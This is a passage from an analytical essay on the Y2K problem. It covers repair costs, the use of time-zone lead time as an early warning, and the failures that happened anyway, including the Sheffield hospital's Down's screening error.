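Organisations with large programs often budgeted by the line. One dollar was a common allowance for assessing, repairing and testing each line, according to the Senate committee. The International Y2K Cooperation Center gives a range of $1 to $2 for 1996. People expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but it fell to a few pennies because automated tools became so good at correcting the code. (Thomas gives the same figures in nearly the same words, so he is probably repeating the Center.)

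Repairing an accounting program of 500,000 lines would have cost $500,000 to $1 million at the 1996 price of $1 to $2 a line, $2 million at $4 a line, and $15,000 at 3 cents a line.

A case in Brown and Campbell helps to check these prices. The railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines of COBOL and expected to need 200,000 hours to convert them, or 100 people for a year. That is 60 lines an hour, so at $1 a line a programmer would bring in $60 an hour, which is believable for skilled work. At 3 cents a line, the same programmer would bring in $1.80 an hour, so the later price is possible only if software did almost all the work.

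The $15,000 figure may also leave out testing, which could take about half of a Y2K budget. If half of the original dollar per line went on testing and the tools saved nothing there, the 500,000-line program would still cost $250,000 to test, for a total of $265,000. The Center says the tools sped up testing too, so the real cost was probably between $15,000 and $265,000, but it gives no separate price for testing.

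Koskinen said the expected shortage of programmers never appeared, because windowing and similar methods saved time and people who finished one system could start on another. Thomas, who was hiring at the time, remembers scarce staff, rising salaries and COBOL programmers coming out of retirement for high pay. His firm had to rent an aircraft hangar and fill the local hotels with consultants for General Motors' European work alone. Both accounts can be true if programmers charged more per hour but needed far fewer hours to fix each line of code.

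The federal government's estimate of its total bill grew by $1.2 billion between February and May 1999, even though correcting code had become cheaper. By then, much of the new money was for other things. When agencies asked for emergency funds that year, 24 organisations cited unplanned outreach or independent checks, and 23 cited new computers and network equipment.

### Repairs and early replacements

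Congress had set aside $3.35 billion for this emergency work. GAO broke down the civilian agencies' plans for about $1.7 billion of it:

| Planned use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repairing, testing and installing systems | $720 million |
| Other, mainly new PCs and network equipment | $655 million |
| Outreach | $137 million |
| Independent checks | $98 million |
| Contingency planning | $77 million |
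| Embedded systems | $36 million |

About 38 percent of the money went to a category that was mainly new equipment. Some agencies said they could not make their old machines compliant. Others said their machines were obsolete and not worth upgrading, which suggests they would soon have replaced them anyway. This money came late in the effort and may not be typical of the whole $8.5 billion. The Defense Department planned to spend more than half of its $935 million on testing.

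Koskinen thought that much of the spending across the economy went to replacing old systems early. Companies had expected to replace these systems within two or three years and decided to do it at once. He estimated that the government replaced inefficient systems with modern ones in 20 to 25 percent of cases.

Early replacement makes the reported cost of Y2K larger than the real cost. Suppose a company plans to buy a $10 million system in 2002 but buys it in 1999 because of Y2K. Its accounts show $10 million in Y2K spending. If it had waited, it could have banked $8.4 million in 1999 at 6 percent interest and had the $10 million by 2002. Y2K has therefore cost it about $1.6 million, or somewhat more if the new system also wears out three years sooner. The company also gets to use the better system in the meantime. If repairing the old system would have cost $2 million, replacing it was cheaper,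 even though replacement added five times as much to the reported total.

Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was like this. Brown and Campbell said Y2K work was often hard to tell from normal maintenance and upgrades, which is why their range was so wide. A May 1999 survey of 37 economic forecasters fits the idea that Y2K led buyers to make some purchases earlier. On average, the forecasters expected Y2K to add 0.3 percent to American output in 1999 and subtract the same amount in 2000, mostly because of stockpiling and the timing of equipment purchases.

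Y2K work also had costs that the usual totals left out. IDC found that companies had paid for it largely by cutting or postponing other projects, and Enterprise Systems Journal's *The Y2K Drain* (1999) criticized all the totals for omitting the value of the software companies had not written. The federal housing department, for example, suspended work on combining three of its most important systems, and the State Department stopped all new development unrelated to Y2K. GAO could not say how much work the government had put off. It is therefore unclear whether the usual totals are too high or too low.

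IDC also thought that some of the money was wasted. It put this "hype tax" at $66 billion to $76 billion worldwide, with up to $41 billion in the United States, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. IDC had looked at how countries such as Russia and Vietnam fared, but the head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that those countries depended much less on technology, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. Even if IDC was right, the waste was less than a quarter of its $320 billion total.

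### Side benefits

The International Y2K Cooperation Center claimed that the work had been useful in other ways. Most organisations had never had a complete list of their systems. Once they made one, many found duplicates they could merge or drop. They also learned which suppliers they depended on, and wrote and tested plans for working without them. Thomas adds that boards began to take computing more seriously, and that more heads of computing reported to a main board director.

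Most of these claims come from people who had organised the work or sold it. Harris Miller, president of the technology industry's trade association, told Computerworld that many companies had been able to eliminate and consolidate programs. Young reports in *Reflection on Y2K* that companies made lasting improvements in how they ran projects, but he managed a project office himself and gathered his evidence by asking scores of people in several companies.

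GAO is a better source because it had audited the agencies, and it gave examples. Postal Service officials said they were improving how the agency documented and tested software. The State Department was working out which of its functions mattered most, as GAO had recommended. The head of the Customs Service had promised to manage other computer projects as strictly as Y2K. But GAO said this in June 1999, while the work was still under way, and some of its examples were only promises. There is firmer evidence that agencies took contingency planning seriously, since civilian and military agencies together assigned about $340 million of emergency money to it. None of these sources reports how many of the inventories were kept up to date after 2000.

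Koskinen went further and suggested that replacing old systems had contributed to the recent growth in productivity. Brown and Campbell thought Y2K mostly had the opposite effect. Nearly all American workers already had jobs, so programmers correcting dates could not build anything new, although early purchases of better equipment made up for some of the loss. They doubted that anyone could measure the effect reliably, because the spending was small relative to the whole economy and spread over several years.

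## Could the midnight sequence across time zones serve as an early warning?

Even an organisation that had spent heavily on repairs could not be sure it had found every fault. But midnight came at different times in different countries. If a product failed in New Zealand, owners of the same product in Europe or America might use the hours before their own rollover to switch it off, run it by hand or repair it.

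| Place | Midnight there, in Washington time | Hours after New Zealand | Hours before the US east coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 6 a.m., 31 December | 0 | 18 |
| Sydney | 8 a.m. | 2 | 16 |
| Tokyo | 10 a.m. | 4 | 14 |
| Moscow | 4 p.m. | 10 | 8 |
| London | 7 p.m. | 13 | 5 |
| US east coast | midnight | 18 | 0 |

A few Pacific islands were earlier still, but New Zealand was the first industrialised country to reach 2000, as Wolf (1999), in *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, pointed out for Reuters. (Wolf puts the US east coast 17 hours behind. New Zealand was 13 hours ahead of Greenwich Mean Time, or GMT, and the east coast is five hours behind it, which makes 18.)

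### The smelters at Tiwai Point and Bell Bay

A well-known precedent was the leap-year fault that shut down an aluminium plant on the 366th day of 1996. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the sister plant in Tasmania got the news in time to switch to manual control, though earlier reports differ.

According to a 1997 New Zealand Press Association report quoted in Gergely (2024), *Happy Leap Day!*, the first failure was at the Tiwai Point smelter on New Zealand's South Island, where all 660 process-control computers stopped together at midnight. This must have been the midnight at which 31 December began, since that was the 366th day. Staff worked through the night, running the potlines (the rows of electric cells that make aluminium) by hand while they looked for the cause. They had fixed the fault and restored normal production by mid-afternoon, but by then five cells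 had overheated beyond repair, and the general manager expected their replacement to cost more than NZ$1 million. The Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania ran the same program, which staff of the aluminium company Comalco had written, and had the same problem two hours later.

Neumann (1995) gives the same account in almost the same words in *Computer-Related Risks*, a book whose chapter on dates he kept updating online. Clare Pinder, who directed New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, also told Wolf that the Tasmanian plant had "the exact same failure" two hours later, although she put it in Hobart, at the other end of the island. All three versions may come from the same press report, but that report quotes the manager of the damaged plant, within about a year of the event.

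The Center's version has more obvious problems. In the passage that Thomas quotes, the Center places the first plant in Western Australia and, a few lines later, in New Zealand. Western Australia cannot be right, because midnight arrives there three hours after it reaches Tasmania, so a plant there could not have warned anyone at Bell Bay. The Center also credits the manual override with saving millions of dollars, which is more than the reported damage at Tiwai Point.

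So the better evidence is that the computers at Bell Bay failed too. The press report mentions no damage there, though, and both accounts could still be partly true if staff, knowing what had happened in New Zealand, controlled the cells by hand to keep them from overheating. In that case the warning would have limited the harm without preventing the failure.

### How much time a warning needs

News of a failure elsewhere is useful only if

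lead time > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to pass on the news + time to apply a remedy.

A manual override can meet this condition with almost no diagnosis. Suppose the staff at Tiwai Point notice the shutdown at once and take half an hour to reach Bell Bay by telephone, able to report only that every control computer stopped at midnight. Bell Bay then needs an hour to get enough people to the cells. That takes 90 minutes in total, within the two hours between the plants. If the people at Tiwai Point are too busy to call for another hour, the total rises to two and a half hours, and Bell Bay's computers stop before its staff are ready. Manual control was not complete protection, since Tiwai Point lost five cells while running by hand, but a plant that expected the shutdown could at least have had its people in place.

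A software patch can't be written until the fault is diagnosed. Tiwai Point took until mid-afternoon, about 15 hours, to find the fault, correct it and return to normal. A patch ready only then would have reached Tasmania 13 hours too late and a plant in London two hours too late. A plant on the US east coast would have had three hours to receive, check and install it, which is very little for software that runs a factory.

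Computer manufacturers had sometimes been faster. At 3 p.m. on 1 November 1992, a clock fault in Tandem computers hit the cash machines and card terminals of Westpac, a bank in New Zealand. According to Neumann, similar failures followed in one time zone after another for about four hours, until the fault was diagnosed and fixed. London was still about nine hours away from 3 p.m., and the problem never reached Europe. Some sites didn't wait for the fix and set their clocks past 3 p.m. or back two years. Like a manual override, these workarounds required knowing only when the machines failed, not why. It also helped that the day was a Sunday.

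Two months later, at midnight on New Year's Eve, a leap-year fault in NCR cash machines began damaging the magnetic stripes on customers' cards at two New Zealand banks. NCR released a fix quickly enough to limit the trouble further west. But the lead time didn't help in November 1989, when a day counter overflowed in an operating system called MTS. The system crashed at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in England, then five hours later on the US east coast, and then across the rest of the country.

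Tandem and NCR could each diagnose one fault on behalf of all their customers. This was possible only for the part of Y2K that came from copied products. A bank in Chicago that had written its own loan program could learn nothing about that program from New Zealand, because nobody there was running it.

### Who kept watch

The President's Council set up an Information Coordination Center in Washington, with a staff of about 175 to 200. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had its own desk there, every sector, such as finance or power, was rated "green", or normal, by default. Contributors reported only incidents that might change this rating. A significant incident would turn the sector yellow, for caution, or red, for serious disruption. The centre could not make decisions, but many of the officials in the room could, which would have saved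 time in a crisis.

FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had about 800 employees on duty, and for the first time emergency managers in all 50 states were at work together before an expected disaster. Many companies also had extra technicians on site. Barrett, writing for the office that managed the government's emergency communications, describes a network of 312 radio stations standing by.

Presuming that every sector is green until it reports a problem can hide failures, because a sector that has lost its telephones is as silent as one with nothing to report. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's public website, Global Status Watch, handled this better. Officials in each country were to enter a colour for each of eight sectors, and according to Howard they could report by telephone or fax if a failure cut them off. The Center counted 159 participating countries and thought the site,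 which was partly intended to prevent panic and rumour, had greatly reassured the public.

The Center also planned regional help desks. Australia and Japan, for example, had chosen electricity experts who could talk engineers in other countries through a repair. But the Center's director, Bruce McConnell, warned that countries should rely on themselves as far as possible, because failures would be "widespread and simultaneous" and everyone might want help at once.

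Nuclear regulators had the most specific plan for using the time differences. The NRC built a Y2K Early Warning System for countries to report whether the rollover had affected their reactors, power grids or telephones. Miraglia (1999) told the Senate in *Year 2000 Readiness of Nuclear Power Plants* that about 25 countries had committed to it by September 1999. Twelve of them practised using it that October, according to the NRC (1999), and by late December 33 of the 34 countries with nuclear power had joined.

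*Agency Contingency Plans for the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Travers, 1999) set out the American half of the plan. From noon on 31 December, a small team of specialists would study any faults at foreign reactors and pass on what mattered to American plants. Noon in Washington was 2 a.m. in Tokyo, so the team would start two hours into the 14 hours between the Japanese and American midnights. A larger team would arrive at 10 p.m. The NRC had also found a way to shorten the last step of a response, by quickly permitting a plant to keep running if a Y2K fault put it in breach of its licence but did not make it unsafe.

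The United States and Russia watched the rollover together for a different reason, to stop anyone from mistaking a computer fault for an attack. If Russia's missile-warning computers failed at midnight in Moscow, its commanders might face blank or false screens for eight hours before the new year reached Washington. The Co-Intelligence Institute, a campaign group alarmed by this danger, reported before the rollover that the US defence secretary, William Cohen, had offered to share early-warning information and exchange up to 80 observers. Officers from both countries eventually watched American missile-warning data together at a temporary centre in Colorado, but they had no part in repairing the computers.

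### What people planned to do with the news

In New Zealand about 100 government staff spent the night in a bunker under the main government building in Wellington. Paul Diamond, a radio reporter who was with them, told RNZ (2024) that they knew a problem there could be an early warning for everyone else. In *y2k call / infoline for the first timezones to switch over*, Abley (1999) explained to colleagues abroad that the country's internet companies had arranged to post their status on a mailing list that operators elsewhere could read. New York State's grid operator, NYISO, began its watch at 6 a.m. on 31 December, midnight in New Zealand, and stayed in constant contact with neighbouring power systems.

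These organisations had already done their repairs, but the time zones could also be an excuse for not doing any. O'Regan (1999), in *Y2K preparedness in power companies, funny (because I don't live there)*, repeated a story that Indonesia's state electricity company planned to watch what happened in Western Samoa, New Zealand and Australia, then use the six hours it had left to make plans. The story is third-hand and O'Regan told it as a joke. Six hours is the correct gap between New Zealand and Jakarta, but Western Samoa was then on the other side of the date line and would be one of the last places to reach 2000. By the lead-time condition, six hours might be enough to send people out to run substations by hand, but not to search a power company's software for date faults, which had taken other companies years.

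### The news on the night

At 2 a.m. New Zealand's commission announced that none of the 12 sectors it was monitoring had reported a Y2K interruption. It sent its reports to the Cooperation Center in Washington, according to Computerworld's *All well says Y2K commission*. *New Zealand OK in Y2K* (1999) reported that the only problem in the country's infrastructure seemed to be overloaded international telephone lines. Pinder had foreseen that callers wanting news might overload the lines, and had arranged for copies of the commission's website on servers in America and Europe. Overloaded lines are a problem for an early-warning system because they delay warnings.

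Watchers also had to separate Y2K faults from ordinary ones. The NZ Herald reported that thousands of farmers in Central Otago lost power early that morning, although the commission knew of no date-related failure in the power supply. Three American nuclear plants shut down on 31 December, which the energy secretary called unusual. On any other day, few people outside the industry would have asked whether the shutdowns were connected. Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* (2000) reported that one plant had a transformer problem, one shut down through human error, and the third had a computer problem that nobody had yet explained.

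Japan provided the best test of how quickly a failure could be diagnosed. Shortly after midnight, a network of radiation monitors around the Shika nuclear plant stopped sending readings to the local government. Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* reported that engineers soon established that the monitors were still collecting data and that the fault seemed to lie in the transmission. But at 11:01 a.m., about eleven hours after the failure, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still could not confirm that Y2K was the cause (*Status of the Ishikawa Prefecture Monitoring System*, 2000). By then it was past 2 a.m. in London and 9 p.m. in Washington, so an American plant with the same equipment would have had about three hours left before midnight and no remedy.

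It could have prepared to do without the equipment, though. When a screen at the Fukushima No. 2 plant failed to show the position of the control rods, the operators checked the position by other means and the plant kept running, according to Deseret News' *Japan Y2K rollover marred by N-plant glitches*. Preparing for a small manual override like this would have required only a report that the screens were failing.

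At least seven American reactors had small Y2K faults that night, all in support systems. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* quotes an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as saying that a restart fixed most of them. Advance notice would have saved very little trouble in those cases. At 1:15 a.m. the NRC announced in *All Nuclear Facilities in Eastern United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) that all 60 plants in the eastern states had come through safely, as it prepared to turn to the 35 in the Midwest.

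By late evening in Washington, about three-quarters of the world, including 311 of its 434 nuclear plants, had entered the new year without a major breakdown. This reassured people further west, but it is harder to learn from a quiet night than from a failure. If a controller fails in Tokyo, the owner of the same model in Ohio knows to expect trouble. But if it keeps working, that may be because the Japanese owner installed a repair that the owner in Ohio has not. The countries that reached midnight first also might not have had comparable equipment. New Zealand has no nuclear power stations, and the first reactor to report was in the far east of Russia, where control systems had little in common with American ones. Some operators also fixed a fault and told nobody, so the next country got no warning.

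### Other clocks and the first working day

Many systems, especially in transport, run on GMT wherever they are. They reached 2000 at the same instant in every country, at 7 p.m. in Washington, 9 a.m. in Tokyo and 1 p.m. in New Zealand, so earlier time zones provided no warning for them. George Molaski, chief information officer at the US Department of Transportation, told Computerworld that midnight GMT was probably more critical for his department than local midnight. About 30 percent of American electricity companies' operations and management systems also ran on GMT. A ground station for American spy satellites failed at midnight GMT.

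Running some systems on GMT had the advantage, for Americans, of spreading out the risk. Staff could deal with those systems in the early evening, five hours before the ones on local time.

Some equipment kept neither GMT nor local time. The NRC's noon team was also on call for chips set to a time zone where midnight came earlier, which might fail before midnight at the plant. Bowen recalls on his blog that trains in Melbourne stopped for about five minutes at around 1 a.m., which was midnight without daylight saving. He says the operators feared a power failure or some other disruption, but nothing happened. Melbourne therefore had at least three midnights, which fell at 12 a.m. (local), 1 a.m. (standard time) and 11 a.m. (GMT) on local clocks.

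A larger weakness of the midnight sequence was that it could not reveal faults in programs nobody was running at midnight. 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, so much office software would not handle the new date until Monday. Thomas Pickering, a senior official at the State Department, warned that night that faults might appear as the business day began, and others might not appear until the first monthly or quarterly reports. Yet some of New Zealand's regional monitoring centres were already closing three hours after midnight. Howard reports that McConnell gave a similar warning about nuclear plants, where errors in management and monitoring systems could slowly reduce the margin of safety over the following weeks.

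The weekend gave office systems more lead time than the time zones did. There were 56 hours between midnight on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, enough to find a fault and often to repair it. Molaski's staff planned to spend that time switching on computers and checking network connections. This would test their own software, which news from New Zealand could not do, and they would not need to set the clocks forward.

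American officials repeated the watch for 29 February, the leap day that some programs would not recognise. Nineteen hours after midnight GMT, they had found only a few faults, according to Nextgov's *Computers leap last hurdle* (2000). A Coast Guard system failed to archive messages because it did not accept the date, and a computer that tracked maintenance equipment at an air force base in Nebraska stopped working. Both systems belonged to the American armed services, so probably no one in New Zealand was running the same programs 18 hours ahead.

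## What failed anyway, and why?

By the end of February 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem knew of hundreds of Y2K faults, most of them small and quickly corrected. Its list rarely includes the reason a fault survived years of repairs and tests. Some programs failed before 31 December 1999, the night their owners were preparing for. Others failed because the repair was faulty or because the owner had not installed a freely available repair. The rest had faults that nobody had found. One of these faults caused the worst documented harm of any Y2K failure, when a British hospital laboratory gave out wrong results for 20 weeks.

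### Card terminals that failed early

On Tuesday 28 December 1999, card terminals in British shops began rejecting valid cards. Racal Electronics made the terminals, and HSBC supplied them to retailers. According to a news report that Thomas quotes, some of the bank's new terminals looked four working days ahead to make sure each sale would go through in that time, but they could not recognise a date in 2000.

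If the terminals counted every weekday as a working day, the calendar explains why the trouble started that Tuesday. Four working days after Monday 27 December was Friday 31 December, but four working days after Tuesday was Monday 3 January 2000. This was a look-ahead failure, and it happened even though the terminals were new.

If the comparison between the two dates was the only fault, the problem would have disappeared at the new year, when both dates fell in 2000. A tester who set a terminal's clock to January 2000 might therefore have seen the terminal work perfectly. To show the problem, the test had to start with the clock set to the last few days of December 1999.

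Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales by the time of the news report, and were reportedly threatening to sue the bank together. They had a reason to overstate the loss, and some customers presumably paid in cash or came back later. The fault was at least obvious, because shop staff and customers both saw the terminal reject the card.

### Repairs that went wrong

At midnight GMT on New Year's Eve, the US Defense Department lost the use of a ground station that processed data from spy satellites. The Senate committee lists the failure but gives no cause. Thomas attributes it to a faulty Y2K repair, in an account that seems to come from Neumann's online forum on computer risks. By that account, the department could process no satellite data for two and a half hours. The fix for that repair then left it with very little data, from only five satellites, for several days.

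The committee pointed out that correcting one part of a program often creates a defect elsewhere. The new defect may have nothing to do with dates, so a test that sets the clock forward won't necessarily find it. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended to fix Y2K problems caused the public works department's new system to print water, sewer and rubbish bills with the wrong data. About 20,000 customers received their corrected bills a month late. The telephone company Ameritech updated its directory software to make it Y2K compliant, and the new version put so many errors into Milwaukee's government listings that the company agreed to reprint that section and deliver it by hand.

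Replacing a system could go wrong on a larger scale. Thomas was an expert witness in a court case about an Australian utility company that lost the ability to collect direct debits, issue accurate bills or monitor its own finances. The company ran out of money, the state government had to rescue it, and new directors took over. Thomas cites this as an example of the damage from replacement systems that companies had installed hastily or left to incompetent or malicious staff. The failure may well have cost more than most of the faults on the Senate committee's list, but a list of date errors could easily leave it out, because a new billing system can fail without getting any dates wrong.

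### Upgrades that owners had not installed

In January 2000 some American shops charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase. The shops used CyberCash's card-processing software and had not installed a free upgrade the company had offered. According to Thomas's list, the charge recurred once a day until someone installed the fix.

Retailers that had not updated a card program called ICVerify could still take cards, but after closing time they could not send the day's sales for settlement in one batch. The committee thought this could affect thousands of small businesses. A small trucking company in Portland could not open its accounts because it had not installed the upgrades to its bookkeeping software. For the same reason, government buildings in Kazakhstan lost the systems that controlled their lifts and air conditioning.

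In these cases the manufacturer had already found the fault and written a repair. The CyberCash upgrade was free, so price can't have been the obstacle. Each owner still had to hear about the upgrade, understand that it was necessary and take the time to install it. Many were small businesses, which trade associations and government campaigns had found the hardest to reach. The shops also had less reason to hurry than their customers did, because the duplicate charges fell first on the customers.

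### Faults that someone soon noticed

Most of the faults that nobody had found beforehand were obvious once they occurred. At 4 a.m. on 1 January, the instruments that report visibility along runways shut down at several British airports. Thomas, the final auditor of the air traffic service's Y2K programme, explains that this happened when a routine check showed that the date on the instruments differed from the date on a master computer. Staff quickly fixed the problem, and nobody was flying at that hour.

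In the United States, systems that warn airports of dangerous changes in the wind displayed an error message at the rollover. Technicians restarted them, and the last one was working again in just over two hours. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch computers also failed, and staff dispatched officers by hand until 19 January.

Other programs kept running but produced plainly absurd answers. A court in South Korea summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95, presumably by dropping a minus sign, and stopped the parents' family allowance. The parents would have noticed the missing money even without seeing the calculation.

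### How the Sheffield laboratory calculated risk

The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield tested the blood of pregnant women from nine hospitals, including its own, to estimate their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Its software dated from 1988 and had worked without trouble for about 12 years. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reported that about 4,000 women had the test between 4 January and 24 May 2000, and that the hospital told 154 of them their risk was low when it was high. *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009), a doctoral thesis that draws on the official inquiry, gives the number as 158.

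The calculation began with the woman's age at the expected birth, because Down's syndrome is more common in the children of older mothers. The software then adjusted the age-related risk by a likelihood ratio. This number measures how much more common her blood results are in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones. For small risks, the calculation is approximately

final risk = age-related risk × likelihood ratio.

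Suppose a woman's age gives her a risk of 1 in 300 and her blood results double it to 1 in 150. The further test, amniocentesis, causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 200 cases, so most centres offered it only to women whose risk was above a cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. She would be offered the test. But if the software calculates her age as much lower than it is, her age-related risk might come out as 1 in 1,200. The same blood results then give a final risk of 1 in 600, and the hospital tells her that her risk is low.

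A 32-year-old woman told Herbert that the hospital had corrected her risk from 1 in 570 to 1 in 150. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* reported that another woman's risk went from 1 in 1,320 to 1 in 80, and that she was taking the first steps towards a group lawsuit. If only the age was wrong, each woman's likelihood ratio stayed the same, so the whole change came from her age-related risk. The software would then have set that risk 3.8 times too low for the first woman and 16.5 times too low for the second.

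In May a laboratory officer corrected the dates of birth of two women, one by a couple of years, and the program's risk scores for them did not change. The program may have been calculating an impossibly low age, perhaps a negative one, and giving every woman the same minimum age-related risk. The results would then have been most misleading for the oldest women, which fits Herbert's report that most of the 154 were over 35.

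### The warnings from nurses and midwives

Staff outside the laboratory suspected a problem almost at once. Chozos reports that a senior maternity nurse at another hospital telephoned in mid-January because she was seeing too few high-risk results. She called again about an older woman whom the laboratory had classed as low-risk, although doctors normally treated every woman over 35 as high-risk. The officer who took the second call asked the colleague who had tested the software for Y2K, who assured her that the testing had gone correctly. She therefore did not record the call in the laboratory's book for reports of abnormal results. The nurse tried once more at the end of January, without success.

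In April the laboratory's computer technician asked for an audit of the results, but nobody carried it out. Around the same time a midwife at a third hospital began calling with the same concern. One of her calls reached the officer who had spoken to the nurse in January, but the officer did not connect the two calls. On 17 May the midwife got through to the head of department and decided to put her concerns in writing as well. The head of department asked for the audit results by the next day. A note with the results appeared on his desk, but he was very busy, with his wife about to give birth, and did not realise what it was.

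The two requests to correct dates of birth also arrived on 17 May, and the officer began to suspect the software because the scores did not change. On 23 May another member of staff read the audit and saw that only 2 percent of the results since January had been high-risk. The next morning one of the original programmers logged in from Hartlepool, then found and corrected the fault within 37 minutes.

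The laboratory produced the audit that found the error only after a midwife had complained several times, and weeks after someone had asked for it. The hospital told the press that the audit was routine, and The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* repeated this after the inquiry.

The women were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the hospital discovered the error. Thomas repeats a different story, in which a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, but the error cannot have come to light that way because the women's babies had not yet been born.

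The midwives had noticed the opposite, a shortage of high-risk results, and the laboratory was in a much better position to see this than they were. If 2 percent of the 4,000 results were high-risk, it had reported about 80. Adding the 154 that it missed gives 234, or almost 6 percent. Spread evenly over 20 weeks and nine hospitals, the numbers look like this:

| High-risk results | With the correct age | As reported |
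|---|---|---|
| Share of all tests | 5.9% | 2% |
| All nine hospitals, per week | about 12 | about 4 |
| One average hospital, per week | 1.3 | 0.4 |

In the first two weeks, a midwife at an average hospital would have expected two or three high-risk results and seen about one, a shortfall that could easily have been chance. The laboratory should have produced about 23 but produced only 8. If someone there had counted the high-risk results each week, they would probably have seen the problem by the end of January.

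According to The Independent, the staff supposed that there was "a different mixture of women coming through". The inquiry concluded that the service's past success had made staff overconfident in the software. The Y2K testing made this worse, because when a nurse reported a clearly wrong result, the laboratory took that testing as proof that the software was right.

### Why this failure did the most harm

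Chozos and The Independent both count two late abortions, but Chozos counts two births of children with Down's syndrome and the newspaper counts four. Both used the inquiry's report, and the newspaper may have mistaken four affected pregnancies for four births. Under either count, these women had lost the chance to make their decision at the normal time. Others who learned in late May that they were at high risk had to decide quickly whether to have amniocentesis. The 32-year-old told Herbert that her risk of miscarriage was now greater because the baby was bigger.

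The laboratory's error was harder to undo than the payment failures. A bank can refund a duplicate charge, and a shop can ask for cash when its terminal fails. The laboratory could correct its records in a day, but the women had already lost weeks that they could not get back. The error also lasted much longer. Shops knew about the Racal fault as soon as a card was rejected, while the laboratory issued wrong results for 20 weeks after the rollover.

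The error was harder to notice because it understated the risk. When the software wrongly rated a woman as low risk, she had no further test that could have contradicted the result. If it had exaggerated the risk, doctors would have offered amniocentesis to far more women than usual, and the extra work and the many normal results would have been hard to miss.

Computer errors in hospitals often stay hidden in this way. Thomas and Thimbleby point out in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* (2018) that an error nobody notices at the time usually comes to light only after something more dramatic, such as harm to a patient. In the Sheffield case, staff at other hospitals did notice the pattern early, but the laboratory didn't act on what they said.

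A simple check might have made the failure obvious on the first working day of the year. If the software had rejected any mother's age below 12 or above 55, it would have stopped with an error message, much as the runway instruments did when their dates disagreed with the master computer's. Many programs still lacked such checks long afterwards. Thomas and Thimbleby describe QRISK, a calculator British doctors used to estimate patients' risk of heart attack and stroke. In 2016 it emerged that other software had been muddling QRISK's 15 inputs when filling them in from patients' records. QRISK's formula did not check any of them, so it produced believable scores from the wrong data. Journalists reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected.

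### Failures on later dates

The leap day, 29 February 2000, caused only scattered faults, such as the one in the Coast Guard's message archive. Norway had more trouble on 31 December 2000, when some of the railway's newest trains, including airport expresses, would not start. Staff got them running by setting the trains' clocks back a month, which gave the manufacturer time to find a proper repair. 31 December was the 366th day of the year, and the 366th day had also stopped the smelter computers in 1996, although the trains may have failed for another reason. Some Y2K testing guides had recommended testing this date.

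Windowing gave some programs a new deadline, which was 1 January 2020 for those with a pivot year of 20. The Senate committee had warned in 2000 that pivot years could cause problems later, and Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many such systems were still in use.

The best-known faults of January 2020 are weak evidence that Y2K repairs had expired. Splunk, whose software searches computer logs, had warned customers that unpatched copies would stop recognising two-digit years on 1 January 2020. But the company was founded in 2003, so this was a similar limit in a program written after 2000. Parking meters in New York stopped accepting cards at the same time, and many people compared this to Y2K. The supplier traced the fault to a security setting that ended on 1 January 2020, which has the same effect as an expired window but a different cause.

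The Senate committee believed that most repairs outside the United States had consisted of turning back the clock, and it said the owners would eventually have to replace those repairs with permanent ones. Any clock set back 28 years and then left alone will roll over from 1999 to 2000 at the end of 2027.

### How reliable is the record?

Official reports left out many faults. Britain and Canada told the International Y2K Cooperation Center that they had no incidents, but the Senate committee's list has nine entries for Britain and five for Canada. The British entries include birth certificates dated 1900 and faults in the monitoring systems of two nuclear power stations, and the Canadian entries include prison doors that failed in British Columbia.

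Companies had even less reason than governments to report faults, and the committee expected most to fix them quietly. According to its list, surveys found computer failures at about 5 percent of private firms in Britain, and more than 15 percent of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. In a country with a million firms, 5 percent would be 50,000 firms, while the committee's examples from the whole world number only a few hundred, so quiet fixes could have hidden many failures. Most of these failures were probably trivial, and some of the firms may have blamed Y2K for ordinary faults.

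The committee's list also includes entries that do not belong there. The committee compiled it from press reports and other sources, and said that it could not verify each incident or be sure that Y2K was the cause. Some entries are not computer failures, such as the bankruptcy of Lamonts, a department store chain that had spent $10 million on new registers and other equipment, and a holiday that a bank in the Philippines declared to prevent mass withdrawals. A few incidents appear twice. The list has separate entries for "South Korea" and "Republic of Korea", and both sets mention an aluminium plant and apartments that lost their heating.

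Accounts of failures at nuclear plants differ widely. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but his source was a news page that had already disappeared from the web. The Senate committee lists only minor faults at American plants and problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish plants. Its most serious nuclear entry is a system failure that cut power generation at a Ukrainian plant by 45 percent but did not shut it down. The 15 could include three American plants that shut down on 31 December, mostly for reasons unrelated to dates. The figure is too poorly sourced to use without a regulator's report to support it.

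Visible failures are also much more likely to be recorded than silent ones. The customer and the merchant both notice when a card is rejected, and a reporter can photograph a sign showing the wrong year. A believable wrong number is recorded as a failure only if someone later checks it, as the Sheffield laboratory eventually did. There may have been similar errors that nobody traced to a date.

Official counting of failures also stopped early. The research firm Gartner expected Y2K problems to peak in mid-2000 and some to last into 2003. But the Senate committee published its list and disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. The Sheffield laboratory went on issuing wrong results for another 12 weeks.

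## Was the effort needed?

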